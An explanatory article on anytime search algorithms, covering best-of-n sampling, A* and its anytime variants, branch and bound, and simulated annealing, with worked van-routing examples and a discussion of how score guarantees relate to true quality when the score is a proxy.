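# Anytime Search: Algorithms That Improve With Compute, and What Their Guarantees Are Worth When the Score Is a Proxy

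## What an anytime algorithm promises

An anytime algorithm can return a valid answer whenever someone stops it, and its answers should improve the longer it runs. Most familiar programs can't do this. A payroll run stopped halfway, for example, produces nothing usable. Anytime algorithms suit problems that are too large to solve exactly and where the available time varies, such as routing a vehicle. Another example, from current AI systems, is having a language model (a program that generates text, including computer code) attempt a task many times and submitting the best attempt.

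Suppose a van must visit four addresses at the corners of a rectangle, 4 km long and 3 km wide, and return to its starting point. It can drive along the sides or the 5 km diagonals. Every round trip uses two of the three pairs of equal legs, so only three trips are possible: 18 km (long sides and diagonals), 16 km (short sides and diagonals) and 14 km (all four sides). A search might begin with the 18 km trip, replace the long sides with the short sides to get 16 km, then replace the diagonals with the long sides to get 14 km. Four addresses are few enough to check every trip by hand, but the search can use the same kind of swap with fifteen addresses, which allow about 44 billion trips. It has a complete round trip from the start, and each successful swap shortens it.

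Garvey and Lesser (1993) give a thirteen-line example of an anytime algorithm in *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence*. It builds a tour quickly and registers it as the current result. Then it repeatedly picks two legs at random, scores the tour with those legs switched, and registers the new tour only if it scores better. The registered tour is the incumbent, the best-scoring answer found so far. The budget is the compute allowed for the task, whether measured in seconds, samples, search steps or money.

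Dean and Boddy coined the name "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988), while working on robot planning. In one of their examples, objects emerge from behind a partition onto a conveyor belt at irregular intervals, and a robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The time available to analyse an image varies, so a classifier that always needs the same number of seconds will often finish late or leave time unused. Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a scheduler can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return some answer whenever they terminate, and whose answers improve "in some well-behaved manner" with time.

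A year earlier, Horvitz (1987) had reached a similar conclusion from medical problems in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*. He objected that theorists gave a computation full value if it finished and none if it did not. A doctor whose patient is gasping for breath can use a rough probability now and may have little use for an exact one later. Horvitz asked for methods that refine a result as computation continues, degrade gracefully when resources run short, and reach the ideal answer when resources are sufficient. Numerical analysts and others had long used such algorithms, as Garvey and Lesser point out, but treating running time as a resource to ration was newer.

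Rationing computation time requires an estimate of how much more time would improve each answer. A performance profile is a curve, or a table of probabilities, that gives answer quality as a function of the computation time used. Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, measured profiles for a robot courier by running its algorithms on randomly generated grid worlds. The courier could use its computation time to shorten the delivery tour or to plan detailed paths between stops, and the profiles let a scheduler compare the two. When returns diminish, giving each slice of processor time to the eligible task with the steepest profile at that point produces a nearly optimal schedule.

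But a profile is only a statistical summary of the algorithm's record on similar problems, so it doesn't guarantee what the run in progress will deliver. In a table that Garvey and Lesser reproduce for a tour-shortening search, runs stopped after one unit of time fell into five different quality bands, and the most common band held 38% of them.

An interruptible algorithm is an anytime algorithm that can be stopped without advance notice, such as the leg-swapping search. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful before that time is up. For example, a route planner given an hour might spend the first half hour ordering the districts and the second half hour ordering the streets within each, so after forty minutes it would have no complete tour. Contract algorithms are often easier to build, and a standard construction makes them interruptible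 but can require up to four times the running time.

### Why the score cannot fall

Write *s*(*x*) for the score of a candidate *x*, with higher meaning better (for a tour, take minus its length). If *x*ₜ is the candidate that the search examines at step *t*, the incumbent's score is

*b*ₜ = max(*b*ₜ₋₁, *s*(*x*ₜ)) ≥ *b*ₜ₋₁.

That completes the proof, which doesn't depend on how well the search chooses tours. A search that proposes tours blindly has the same guarantee as a clever one, and so does a search that deliberately goes through bad tours to escape a dead end, because the guarantee covers only the answer the search would return if stopped.

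The proof requires the search to evaluate its own objective on every candidate and to get the same number each time it evaluates the same one. Tour length easily meets this condition, but the conveyor-belt robot cannot compute whether its label for an object is correct, so it cannot prevent a wrong later guess from replacing a right early one. Dean and Boddy assumed that longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, which is a claim about averages. When Horvitz's medical system estimates a probability by random simulation, the expected precision likewise improves with time, but a particular estimate can still become less accurate as the simulation runs.

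A score can also go stale. Dean and Boddy assume that utility rises steadily, but they note that this can fail when the world changes and the observations behind a plan become obsolete. For example, if the incumbent is a route scored on this morning's road map, its score may be wrong if the roads have changed since.

### Four promises

People who call a method "anytime" may have any of four guarantees in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

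1. Within one run, the score of the returned answer never falls.
2. A larger budget never gives a worse-scoring answer than a smaller one.
3. The search can state a limit on how far the incumbent is from the optimum.
4. With enough time, the search reaches the optimum.

Keeping the incumbent secures the first. It also secures the second when the longer run simply continues the shorter one, but often the budget is a setting that changes the search from the start. Beam search, for example, explores a problem level by level and keeps only the *k* most promising partial solutions at each level, where *k* is the beam width. Lemons, Linares López and colleagues (2022), in *Beam Search*, tested it on 100 instances of the sliding-tile 15-puzzle at every width from 30 to 1,000. On average, 30% of the widths gave a worse solution than the width just below. A wider beam admits partial solutions that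 look promising only because the estimate of their remaining cost is wrong, and their descendants can crowd out the partial solution that led the narrower search to a better answer. Lemons and colleagues also give a variant that provably avoids this problem, but remembering the best answer within each run is not enough to prevent it.

A limit on the remaining error, called a suboptimality bound, requires information about answers the search has not examined. The van must take one leg into each corner and one leg out, and the two shortest legs at each corner are 3 km and 4 km. These add up to 28 km over the four corners, but each leg touches two corners, so halving the total gives 14 km. No round trip can be shorter than that, so if the search has found the 16 km trip, that trip is at most 2 km, or about 14%, longer than the optimum.

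Boddy and Dean report figures that are weaker than a guaranteed bound. When their tour-improvement algorithm ran to completion, its tours averaged within 2% of the optimal length in the grid world, and they cite about 8% for such algorithms on tours of 100 cities. An average over past problems doesn't limit the error on the next one. Horvitz reserved "approximation" for a strategy with a well-defined margin of error and called a strategy of uncertain performance a "heuristic".

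The same figures suggest that leg-swapping need not converge to the optimum either. It can stop at a tour that no single swap shortens, even though a quite different tour is shorter. *Triangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that does converge. It widens and deepens its exploration on every pass and discards only partial solutions whose estimated total cost is no lower than the cost of the best solution found so far. Given unlimited time and memory, it will return an optimal solution if one exists. This guarantee depends on an admissible heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining cost to a goal that never exceeds the true cost. If the estimate were too high, the search could discard the best solution.

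A guarantee of convergence is less useful than it sounds to someone with a deadline. A program that proposes random tours forever will find the shortest one with probability one, but nothing in its output will show that it has. A user who wants to know how good the current answer is needs a bound on how far it is from optimal.

### Best-of-n

The simplest anytime search is best-of-*n*, which draws *n* candidate answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. It is interruptible if the program keeps an incumbent, the best candidate so far, because anyone can then stop it after any number of samples and use that candidate. Best-of-*n* suits language models because drawing another candidate only requires running the model again on the same request with new random choices.

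How much does a larger *n* buy? Raw scores differ from task to task, so it helps to replace each score by its quantile, the fraction of the model's own answers that score lower. An answer at quantile 0.9 outscores 90% of what the model would produce. If ties are negligible, the quantile of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all *n* draws fall below *u* is *u*ⁿ, so the winner's quantile has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and its expected value is

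∫₀¹ *u* · *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = *n*/(*n* + 1).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the same expression as a win rate, the probability that the best of *n* answers outscores one fresh answer from the unmodified model. By symmetry, each of the *n* + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh answer beats all the others with probability 1/(*n* + 1), and the best of *n* wins with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

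| Samples drawn (*n*) | Expected quantile of the winner | Chance that the next draw replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from one sample to four adds 0.30 to the expected best score, while going from nine to ninety-nine adds only 0.09. Each halving of the distance to the top takes roughly twice as many samples. In 99 draws the search replaces its incumbent only about four times on average, so it discards most of the candidates it draws.

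The score cannot fall within a run, but a separate run with a larger budget can score lower, even though larger budgets do better on average. If one run draws four samples and a fresh run draws nine, the best of the thirteen is equally likely to be any of them, so the smaller run wins with probability 4/13, or about 31%. Best-of-n also gives no bound on how much better the best possible answer would be. It converges only to the highest score that the model has some chance of producing, so more sampling will not help if the model never generates the right kind of answer.

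Quantiles also don't show the size of the gain. If nearly all of a model's answers have almost the same score, moving from the middle of the range to the top hardly matters. A larger *n* also has a drawback besides the extra compute. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes how it raises the reward but moves the selected answers further from the base model's ordinary output. The usual formula for this drift, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 0.6 at *n* = 4 and 3.6 at *n* = 99. The formula can overstate the true divergence, sometimes by a great deal.

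### The score and what it stands for

A search maximises a measurable score, such as the negative length of a tour, the share of tests a program passes, or the output of a reward model trained to predict human ratings. When the score stands in for what people want, it is a proxy score. True quality is how good an answer is by the standard of the people the search should serve.

Early researchers already recognized this gap. Horvitz distinguished the precision of a computed probability from its value to the user. In his intensive-care example, precision keeps rising after the value, minus the harm from delay, has peaked. Boddy and Dean wanted their courier to finish its deliveries quickly, but they scored tours by distance. They acknowledged that a longer tour can sometimes be expected to take less time than a shorter one. They still used distance because their statistics let them predict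 only the total length of an improved tour, not how that length would be divided among the legs.

If traffic slows the van to 20 km/h on the long sides of its rectangle, and it drives everything else at 40 km/h, the 18 km trip takes 39 minutes, the 16 km trip takes 24, and the 14 km trip takes 33. The first swap reduces both distance and time. The second improves the score again but adds nine minutes to the trip. The search still worked correctly, because the score never got worse, the bound of 14 km is still valid, and the search reached the optimum, but the driver would have been better off if it had stopped one step earlier.

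All four promises are about the score, and the proof that the incumbent never gets worse holds for any score, including a bad one. An AI system that spends more compute on a task and judges its results with tests or a reward model gets the same guarantees, and they still cover only the score. How the proxy fails and how strongly the search optimizes it determine how far those guarantees extend to true quality, and whether a larger budget narrows or widens the gap between score and quality.

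## Searches that report how far they may be from the best answer

The suboptimality bound for the van's round trip relied on a lower bound of 14 km, which came from a separate argument about the legs at each corner. Some searches compute a lower bound themselves and tighten it as they run. Many of them extend A∗ (pronounced "A star"), a 1968 method for finding the shortest route through a network. The network can be a road map, or it can represent a puzzle or a robot arm, with each position as a junction and each move as a road with an assigned length.

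### How A∗ finds the cheapest route

Suppose the van has to drive from a depot to a single customer. Roads lead from the depot to junctions P (4 km), Q (3 km) and R (4 km). Q and R each have a 7 km road to the customer. P is across a river from the customer, so from there the van must drive 6 km to a bridge and then another 2 km to the customer. The route through Q is the shortest at 10 km, followed by R at 11 km and P at 12 km.

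A∗ has to find these totals. It keeps an open list of places that it has reached but not yet explored beyond. For each place *n* on the list, it stores *g*(*n*), the lowest cost it has found for getting there, and *h*(*n*), an estimate of the cost still to come. At each step it removes the place with the lowest *g* + *h* and expands it, which means following every road out of it and adding the places at the other ends to the list. If a road gives a lower-cost way to a place the search has already reached, the search updates that place's *g*. It stops when the place it removes is the goal.

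For the van, *h* can be the straight-line distance to the customer. This estimate is admissible because no road is shorter than a straight line.

| Place | Driven so far (*g*) | Straight line to customer (*h*) | *g* + *h* | *g* + 2*h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| R | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Bridge | 10 | 1 | 11 | 12 |

A∗ expands the depot, then P, Q and R. The open list then contains the customer, at 10 km through Q, and the bridge, at 11 km. A∗ removes the customer from the list and returns the 10 km route. It never explores beyond the bridge, because any route that crosses it is at least 11 km long.

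The proof that A∗ returns an optimal route uses the fact that, until the search has found such a route, the open list always contains some place *n* that lies on an optimal route and that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. The depot is such a place at the start, and when the search expands one, a later place along the route replaces it. If the optimal route has cost *C*, then *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*) ≤ *C*, because *h* never overestimates. When the search removes the goal from the list, the goal's *h* is zero, so its priority is the cost of the route found. That priority was the lowest on the list, so it is at most *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), and the cost of the route is therefore at most *C*.

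### Weighted A∗

A∗ can be very slow on large networks, because it spends most of its time comparing routes that are all close to optimal. Weighted A∗, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, multiplies the estimate *h* by a weight *w* greater than 1 and removes the place with the lowest *g* + *w*·*h* from the list. Places that look close to the goal move up the list, so the search heads for the goal more directly.

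The first route it returns costs at most *w* times the optimum. The proof uses the same place *n* as before:

*g*(*n*) + *w*·*h*(*n*) ≤ *w*·(*g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)) ≤ *w*·*C*.

When the search removes the goal, the goal's priority is no higher than *n*'s, so the route costs no more than *w*·*C*.

With *w* = 2, the search expands the depot, P and the bridge, and returns the 12 km route. This route is 1.2 times as long as the optimum, while the guarantee allows up to 20 km. The search made three expansions where A∗ made four, and the saving can be far larger on hard problems.

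### Continuing after the first route

Weighted A∗ normally stops at its first route, but Hansen and Zhou (2011) point out in *Anytime Heuristic Search* that there is no reason to stop there. Their algorithm, Anytime Weighted A∗, develops an idea that Hansen and others proposed in 1997. It keeps the first route as an incumbent and continues with the same open list and the same weight. It uses the weighted priority *g* + *w*·*h* to choose what to expand next. It discards any place where the unweighted sum *g* + *h* is at least the incumbent's cost, because no route that continues from there can be an improvement.

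The open list also supplies the suboptimality bound. Write *U* for the incumbent's cost and *L* for the lowest *g* + *h* on the list. Since the list contains a place *n* with *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*) ≤ *C*, *L* is at most *C*, and the incumbent costs at most *U*/*L* times the optimum. For the van with *w* = 2, the run goes as follows:

| Place just expanded | Incumbent (*U*) | Lower bound (*L*) | Reported bound (*U*/*L*) | True ratio (*U*/*C*) |
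|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | none | 6 | none | none |
| P | none | 8 | none | none |
| Bridge | 12 km | 8 km | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Q | 10 km | 9 km | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| R | 10 km | 10 km | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After expanding Q, the search has found the optimal route, which is 10 km, but this isn't yet proven because R might still lead to a 9 km route. Expanding R produces only an 11 km route. The open list is then empty, which proves that no route is shorter than 10 km.

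Real problems often show the same lag between finding the best answer and proving that it is the best. When Hansen and Zhou aligned sets of five protein sequences, which they treat as a shortest-path problem, the search found an optimal alignment after 10% of its running time and used the other 90% to prove it optimal. The lag varied widely across eight problems from planning competitions. With a weight of 2, the search found an optimal plan within the first 0.2% of its expansions on one problem, but only after 98.6% on another. A loose bound is therefore weak evidence that the incumbent is bad.

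Anytime Weighted A∗ needs more expansions than A∗ to prove optimality, but the proof doesn't always take longer. On one of the planning problems, it finished in 249 seconds, compared with 368 for A∗, and stored about 7.8 million positions instead of 21 million. The solutions it found early let it discard positions that A∗ would have stored.

Hansen and Zhou's version accepts a route as soon as it generates the goal, without waiting for the goal to reach the front of the list. The user gets an answer sooner. The factor *w* may not apply to an answer accepted this early, but the ratio *U*/*L* remains valid.

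### Lowering the weight

A high weight helps weighted A∗ find a first route quickly, but keeping that weight fixed can delay the proof that a route is optimal. Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun (2003) proposed starting with a high weight and lowering it in steps. Their algorithm, Anytime Repairing A∗ (ARA∗), keeps the *g* values from earlier passes, whereas restarting weighted A∗ at each weight would repeat a lot of work.

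A weighted search can expand a place before it has found the best route there. If it later finds a better one, it has to expand the place again to update the routes that go through it, and this can happen many times. ARA∗ expands each place at most once per pass. If it finds a better route to a place it has already expanded, it puts the place on a separate list, and moves that list back to the open list when the next pass begins. Likhachev and colleagues prove that each pass still returns a route within *w* times the optimum.

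At the end of each pass, ARA∗ reports the smaller of *w* and *U*/*L*. It takes *L* as the lowest *g* + *h* across both lists, because the place that guarantees *L* ≤ *C* could be on either list. On the van's map, a pass with *w* = 2 finds the 12 km route and reports 1.5. Lowering *w* to 1.5 reduces Q's priority to 10.5, so the second pass expands Q, finds the 10 km route and reports 1.11. A third pass with *w* = 1 expands R and reports 1. The three passes make five expansions, whereas three fresh searches would make ten.

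Likhachev and colleagues tested ARA∗ on a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than 3 billion possible positions. With a starting weight of 3, it found a first trajectory in about 0.05 seconds, while a search for the optimal trajectory ran out of memory. In a harder version, where moving the joints near the base costs more, ARA∗ guaranteed a trajectory within 4.5 times the optimum after 11.7 seconds. An earlier form of Hansen and Zhou's algorithm took 8.8 minutes to reach the same bound, and repeated fresh searches took 27.4 minutes. After half an hour, ARA∗ had a trajectory of cost 200 and a bound of 3.92. That bound was valid but loose, since the optimum could have been anywhere between about 51 and 200.

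Hansen and Zhou dispute that ARA∗'s changes help in general. They suggest that its advantage on the robot arm may have come partly from starting weights of 3, 10 and 30, which are high for an algorithm that never lowers them. The two algorithms performed about equally on five of their eight planning problems, and ARA∗ was slower on the other three. On the eight-tile sliding puzzle with a starting weight of 3, ARA∗ took seven times as long. While ARA∗ has a place set aside, it cannot improve any route through it, which does the most harm when good solutions are rare. A robot arm has many near-optimal trajectories, so another one is usually available.

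### Removing the schedule

ARA∗ needs a starting weight and a step size, and good values vary from problem to problem. van den Berg, Shah and colleagues (2011), in *ANA*, remove both settings. Their Anytime Nonparametric A∗, or ANA∗, expands the place with the highest value of

*e*(*n*) = (*U* − *g*(*n*)) / *h*(*n*).

The numerator is the most that the rest of a route through *n* can add to *g*(*n*) without the total exceeding *U*, and the denominator is the estimate of how much it will add. The ratio *e*(*n*) is also the largest weight *w* at which *g*(*n*) + *w*·*h*(*n*) does not exceed *U*. By always expanding the place with the highest *e*, ANA∗ therefore in effect uses the greediest weight that could still lead to a better route, and adjusts it at every step. Until it finds a first route, *U* is infinite and ANA∗ expands the place with the smallest *h*.

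The highest *e* on the open list is itself a suboptimality bound. For the place *n* on an optimal route, *h*(*n*) is at most *C* − *g*(*n*), so

*e*(*n*) ≥ (*U* − *g*(*n*)) / (*C* − *g*(*n*)) ≥ *U*/*C*.

The last step holds because subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction that is at least 1 cannot make it smaller. On the van's map, ANA∗ also finds the 12 km route first. Q then has *e* = (12 − 3)/5 = 1.8 and R has 1.6, so ANA∗ reports 1.8 and expands Q. With the 10 km route as incumbent, R has *e* = (10 − 4)/5 = 1.2, so ANA∗ reports 1.2, expands R and finishes. Hansen and Zhou's ratio is lower at both points, at 1.5 and 1.11, because (*U* − *g*)/*h* is at least *U*/(*g* + *h*) wherever *g* + *h* is below *U*. A program that runs ANA∗ can compute both bounds and report the lower one.

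Van den Berg and colleagues compared ANA∗ with ARA∗ at a range of starting weights. On a six-joint arm, ANA∗ found the optimum in 5.0 seconds, while the best ARA∗ run took 36.8. On a protein alignment problem, ANA∗ improved its answer 52 times, against 16 for the best ARA∗ run. But ANA∗ has to recompute its priorities whenever it finds a better solution, and on a large grid with obstacles it made so many small improvements that this slowed it down. After 50 seconds ARA∗ had a better route on that grid, and ANA∗ took another 193 seconds to match it. The best starting weight for ARA∗ was 30 on the same grid without obstacles and 500 with them, so a good weight is hard to guess. *Potential-based bounded-cost search and Anytime Non-Parametric A*, by Stern, Felner and colleagues, reports that a second research group reached the same algorithm independently.

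### How the variants compare

Thayer and Ruml (2010), in a paper also titled *Anytime Heuristic Search*, made a broader comparison of three kinds of anytime search: those that continue with the same settings, as Anytime Weighted A∗ does; those that repair, as ARA∗ does; and those that restart from the beginning with a lower weight. They tested each kind with several underlying searches on eight benchmarks, including sliding tiles, grid maps, robot navigation, the travelling salesman problem (the van's round trip with many addresses) and a robot vacuum cleaner. On one set of grid maps, they scored each search by the area under its solution-quality curve over 300 seconds, so a perfect answer from the start would score 300. With weighted A∗ as the underlying search, continuing scored 263, restarting 288 and repairing 299.

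Repairing was the strongest approach overall. Thayer and Ruml attribute this to the delayed re-expansion that Hansen and Zhou criticised. On a grid, a search keeps finding slightly better paths to cells it has already expanded, and re-expanding those cells immediately each time can multiply the work by orders of magnitude. They also note that Hansen and Zhou's version of ARA∗ lowered the weight only by fixed steps, whereas the original can lower it directly to the reported bound when that is lower.

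A newer comparison, *Rectangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023), makes the ranking look less settled. Each algorithm had five minutes and 7.5 GB of memory on seven benchmarks. ARA∗ did best on the grid maps but markedly worse than its rivals on the 24-tile puzzle, on stacking blocks and on sorting pancakes by flipping the top of the stack. Rectangle search, which widens and deepens as triangle search does, did best on the tile puzzles and, with a deeper setting, on the pancakes. The difference depends on how the estimate misleads the search. If the goal is just outside a large room and the exit is back near the start, a search guided by *g* and *h* may explore nearly the whole room before trying the exit. Rectangle search finds the exit sooner because it keeps returning to its early choices. When the goal lies beyond a series of small obstacles, returning to early choices wastes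 effort, and ARA∗ does better.

Both comparisons score the incumbent against the best known solution, so their rankings show which search gives good answers early. A different search might be best at proving that its answers are good.

### Branch and bound

Thayer and Ruml also tried depth-first branch and bound, which follows one partial solution to the end before trying another and discards any that cannot beat the incumbent. It performed poorly everywhere except on the travelling salesman problem. Every tour of 100 cities has 100 legs, so following a partial tour to the end always produces a complete one. Paths through a grid have no fixed length, and on maps that A∗ solved in under two seconds, branch and bound found no route in five minutes.

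Branch and bound is much more successful in integer programming, which minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints when some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a firm has to move 11 pallets and can hire large vans, which carry 5 pallets for £40, and small vans, which carry 3 for £27. If the firm could hire fractions of a van, the cheapest plan would be 2.2 large vans for £88. Allowing fractions only adds options, so no whole-number plan can cost less, and £88 is a lower bound. Rounding up to three large vans gives a first incumbent of £120.

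The solver then splits the problem by the number of large vans. With at least three, no plan costs less than £120. With at most two, the cheapest fractional plan costs £89, and rounding it up gives two large vans and one small one for £107. This plan becomes the incumbent and eliminates the case with three or more large vans, since those plans all cost more. Two large vans alone can't carry 11 pallets, so the firm needs at least one small van, which raises the lower bound to £91. The solver then splits on the number of large vans again. With two, the total is at least £107. With at most one, the cheapest plan is one large van and two small ones, which costs £94 and carries exactly 11 pallets. The incumbent and the lower bound are now both £94.

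Each unsolved part of the problem corresponds to a place on A∗'s open list, and the cost of its cheapest fractional plan corresponds to *g* + *h*. The lowest of these costs is *L*, the cost of the best whole-number plan found so far is *U*, and the optimality gap is *U* − *L*. In the van-hire example, the gap shrinks from £32 to £18, then £16, and finally zero.

Solvers also run quick side methods, such as the rounding above, to find good incumbents early. Researchers call these primal heuristics, where "heuristic" means a method for finding answers, not an estimate like *h*. *Measuring the Impact of Primal Heuristics* (Berthold, 2012) describes them as incomplete methods that often find good solutions "without any warranty". The solver's guarantee still holds because the lower bound comes from the fractional problems, and a better incumbent only helps the solver discard more of them.

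The time a solver takes to prove optimality is a poor measure of these methods, because a good incumbent is useful long before the proof. In the published article of the same name, Berthold (2013) introduces the primal integral, which depends on how good the incumbents are and when the solver finds them. For a problem with positive costs it is

∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) = (*U*(*t*) − *C*)/*U*(*t*),

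and *p*(*t*) = 1 before the first incumbent. Lower is better. Suppose a solver finds the £120 plan after 1 second, the £107 plan after 3 and the £94 plan after 6. Its primal integral is 1 + 2 × 0.217 + 3 × 0.121, or about 1.8. A solver that finds nothing for 4 seconds and then the £94 plan scores 4.0, although it reaches the optimum sooner. Berthold estimates that primal heuristics improve solvers' performance in finding good incumbents by around 80%.

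The primal integral is still in use. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) describes adding it to a public solver benchmark, alongside older measures such as time to optimality. Berthold and Csizmadia (2020) use a variant, the confined primal integral, to choose between two solver settings that differ in speed and solution quality. But computing the primal integral requires knowing *C*, or at least the best solution anyone has found, so researchers compute it after the run, and someone deciding during a run whether to stop the solver has only the gap.

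### What breaks the bound

All these bounds assume that the estimate never exceeds the real remaining distance. Suppose the van's map gives an estimate of 10 km for Q, but the real remaining distance is 7 km. Anytime Weighted A∗ with *w* = 2 finds the 12 km route through P and then the 11 km route through R. It then discards Q because *g* + *h* is 13, which exceeds 11. Its list is now empty, so it reports that the 11 km route is optimal, although the route through Q is only 10 km. The incumbent never got worse during the run, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

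If *h* can overestimate but never exceeds *k* times the real remaining cost, the search can wrongly discard the optimal route only when the incumbent already costs at most *k*·*C*. This guarantee is useful only if *k* is known. Hansen and Zhou suggest a safer method that uses two estimates. The search can use any estimate, however unreliable, to choose what to expand next, as long as it uses a separate admissible one to choose what to discard and to calculate *L*. With 10 km for ordering and the straight-line 5 km for discarding, the search would reach Q last but would still expand it and find the 10 km route.

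Memory is the other weak point, because the A∗ family stores every place it might return to. On a problem involving an arm with 20 joints, which has over 10²⁶ possible positions, neither ANA∗ nor ARA∗ could prove its answer optimal before memory ran out. A search that stops at that point with its open list intact still has a valid incumbent and a valid bound, but it has neither if memory runs out before it finds anything. A greedier search isn't always quicker. On a planning problem based on the card game FreeCell, Hansen and Zhou's algorithm with a weight of 2 found a plan and proved it optimal after 2.7 million expansions. With a greedier weight of 5, it ran out of memory after more than 35 million expansions without finding any plan.

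Discarding part of the open list to save memory can make the bound false. If the van's search drops Q after finding the 12 km route, it goes on to find the 11 km route through R, empties its list and again reports that 11 km is optimal. Beam search also discards places, so an empty list doesn't prove that its best route is optimal. A search that drops places can keep its bound valid by recording the lowest *g* + *h* among them. Here that is 8 km, so the search would correctly report that the 11 km route is at most 1.375 times as long as the shortest route.

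Recursive best-first search, which Richard Korf published in 1993, keeps records of this kind. It stores the current path and the alternatives beside it, and for each region it discards, it keeps only the lowest priority found there. Hansen and Zhou built an anytime version that also records the lowest unweighted *g* + *h*, so it can still report a bound. On 100 fifteen-tile puzzles, which A∗ couldn't solve optimally within the available memory, the anytime version with a weight of 1.3 proved its solutions optimal in 25% fewer steps on average than the unweighted version. But it has to regenerate whatever it discarded, which took too much time to be practical on problems where many paths lead to the same position, including Hansen and Zhou's planning and alignment problems.

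## Searches that converge without saying how close they are

Anytime Weighted A∗ can report a suboptimality bound because its open list covers every route that might still beat the incumbent. Many searches keep no such list. They move from one complete answer to another, or grow a tree from random samples, and the main theorem about them is that the answer approaches the optimum as the running time goes to infinity.

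A proof that a search converges puts no constraint on any finite run. A convergent search that is made to sit idle for its first billion steps still converges, because a billion steps are a negligible part of an infinite run. By contrast, a bound reported when the search stops guarantees something about one particular answer, for example that the van's 12 km route is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. The bound holds whatever the search would have done with more time.

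### Simulated annealing

Leg-swapping can get stuck at a tour that no single swap shortens. Simulated annealing, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 1983 and Černý in 1985, escapes by sometimes accepting a longer tour. At each step it picks a random tour one swap away from the current one and computes Δ, the change in length. If Δ is zero or negative, the search moves to the new tour. Otherwise it moves with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. For example, it accepts a swap that adds 2 km about 61% of the time at *T* = 4 km and about 2% of the time at *T* = 0.5 km.

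If the temperature stays fixed and the search is as likely to propose a swap as its reverse, then in the long run it spends time at each tour in proportion to exp(−*J*/*T*), where *J* is the tour's length. The van's three round trips are 14, 16 and 18 km long, so the search would spend 51% of its time at the shortest when *T* = 4 and 98% when *T* = 0.5. But at a low temperature, the search takes very long to climb out of a bad region. Simulated annealing therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually, following a cooling schedule *T*(*t*).

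The current tour gets worse many times during the search. In *Simulated Annealing*, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis advise storing the incumbent, the best tour found so far, separately so that it never gets worse. The classical convergence theorem is about the current tour.

Suppose the search is at a 50 km tour, and every series of swaps from there to the shortest tour passes through some tour of at least 60 km. The search then has to climb at least 10 km. Let *d*∗ be the largest climb that any starting tour requires when the search takes the easiest way out. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, proved that, for a temperature that falls to zero, the probability that the current tour is optimal tends to 1 if and only if

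Σₜ exp(−*d*∗/*T*(*t*)) = ∞.

Each term is roughly the chance of making the hardest climb at step *t*, so the condition ensures that the search keeps getting chances to escape. With the schedule *T*(*t*) = *d*/log *t*, each term equals *t* to the power −*d*∗/*d*, and the sum is infinite exactly when *d* ≥ *d*∗.

Cooling to a temperature *T* on this schedule takes exp(*d*/*T*) steps. With *d* = *d*∗ = 10 km and a million steps per second, the times are as follows:

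| Temperature | Steps needed | Time | Chance of accepting a swap that adds 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 22,000 | 0.02 seconds | 37% |
| 0.5 km | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 8 minutes | 14% |
| 0.25 km | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 7,500 years | 2% |

Each halving of the temperature squares the number of steps needed. The user also rarely knows *d*∗, since measuring it requires knowing where the best tours are and what lies between them and the other tours.

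Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis show that the theorem gives little reason to prefer annealing. They count a run as a failure if it never visits an optimal answer, since the search can store the best answer it has found. Their upper bound on the probability of failure falls as a power of the running time with logarithmic cooling, but exponentially with a fixed temperature, even an infinite one, at which the search accepts every swap regardless of length. A random walk therefore has the better guarantee for very long runs. They call such analyses "largely irrelevant" because the constants in them are often larger than the number of possible answers. Such analyses cannot even establish that annealing is better than checking every answer.

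Results about finite running times were rare at the time. Sasaki and Hajek proved one for the problem of pairing up as many nodes of a network as possible when each node has a limited number of links. They showed that annealing at a fixed temperature takes an expected time of at most order *n*⁵ for *n* nodes, which is slower than other methods.

In practice, people cool much faster than Hajek's condition allows. In the experiments by Johnson and colleagues that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review, the temperature shrank by a constant factor at each step. The sum in Hajek's condition is then finite, so the search can stay trapped forever. Annealing still found better travelling-salesman tours than repeated runs of simple leg-swapping, although a specialised method by Lin and Kernighan consistently did better. The evidence for annealing comes from experiments like these, because the schedule with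 the guarantee is too slow to use.

### Random trees for robot motion

A robot arm can take a continuous range of positions. A∗ can search a grid of them, but its guarantee then covers only paths on that grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of joints. The rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, uses no grid. It picks a random collision-free position, finds the nearest position already in its tree, and moves from there towards the new one by at most a fixed step. If the segment is free of collisions, RRT adds it to the tree. If some path keeps a little clearance from the obstacles, the probability that RRT has not found a path falls exponentially with the number of samples.

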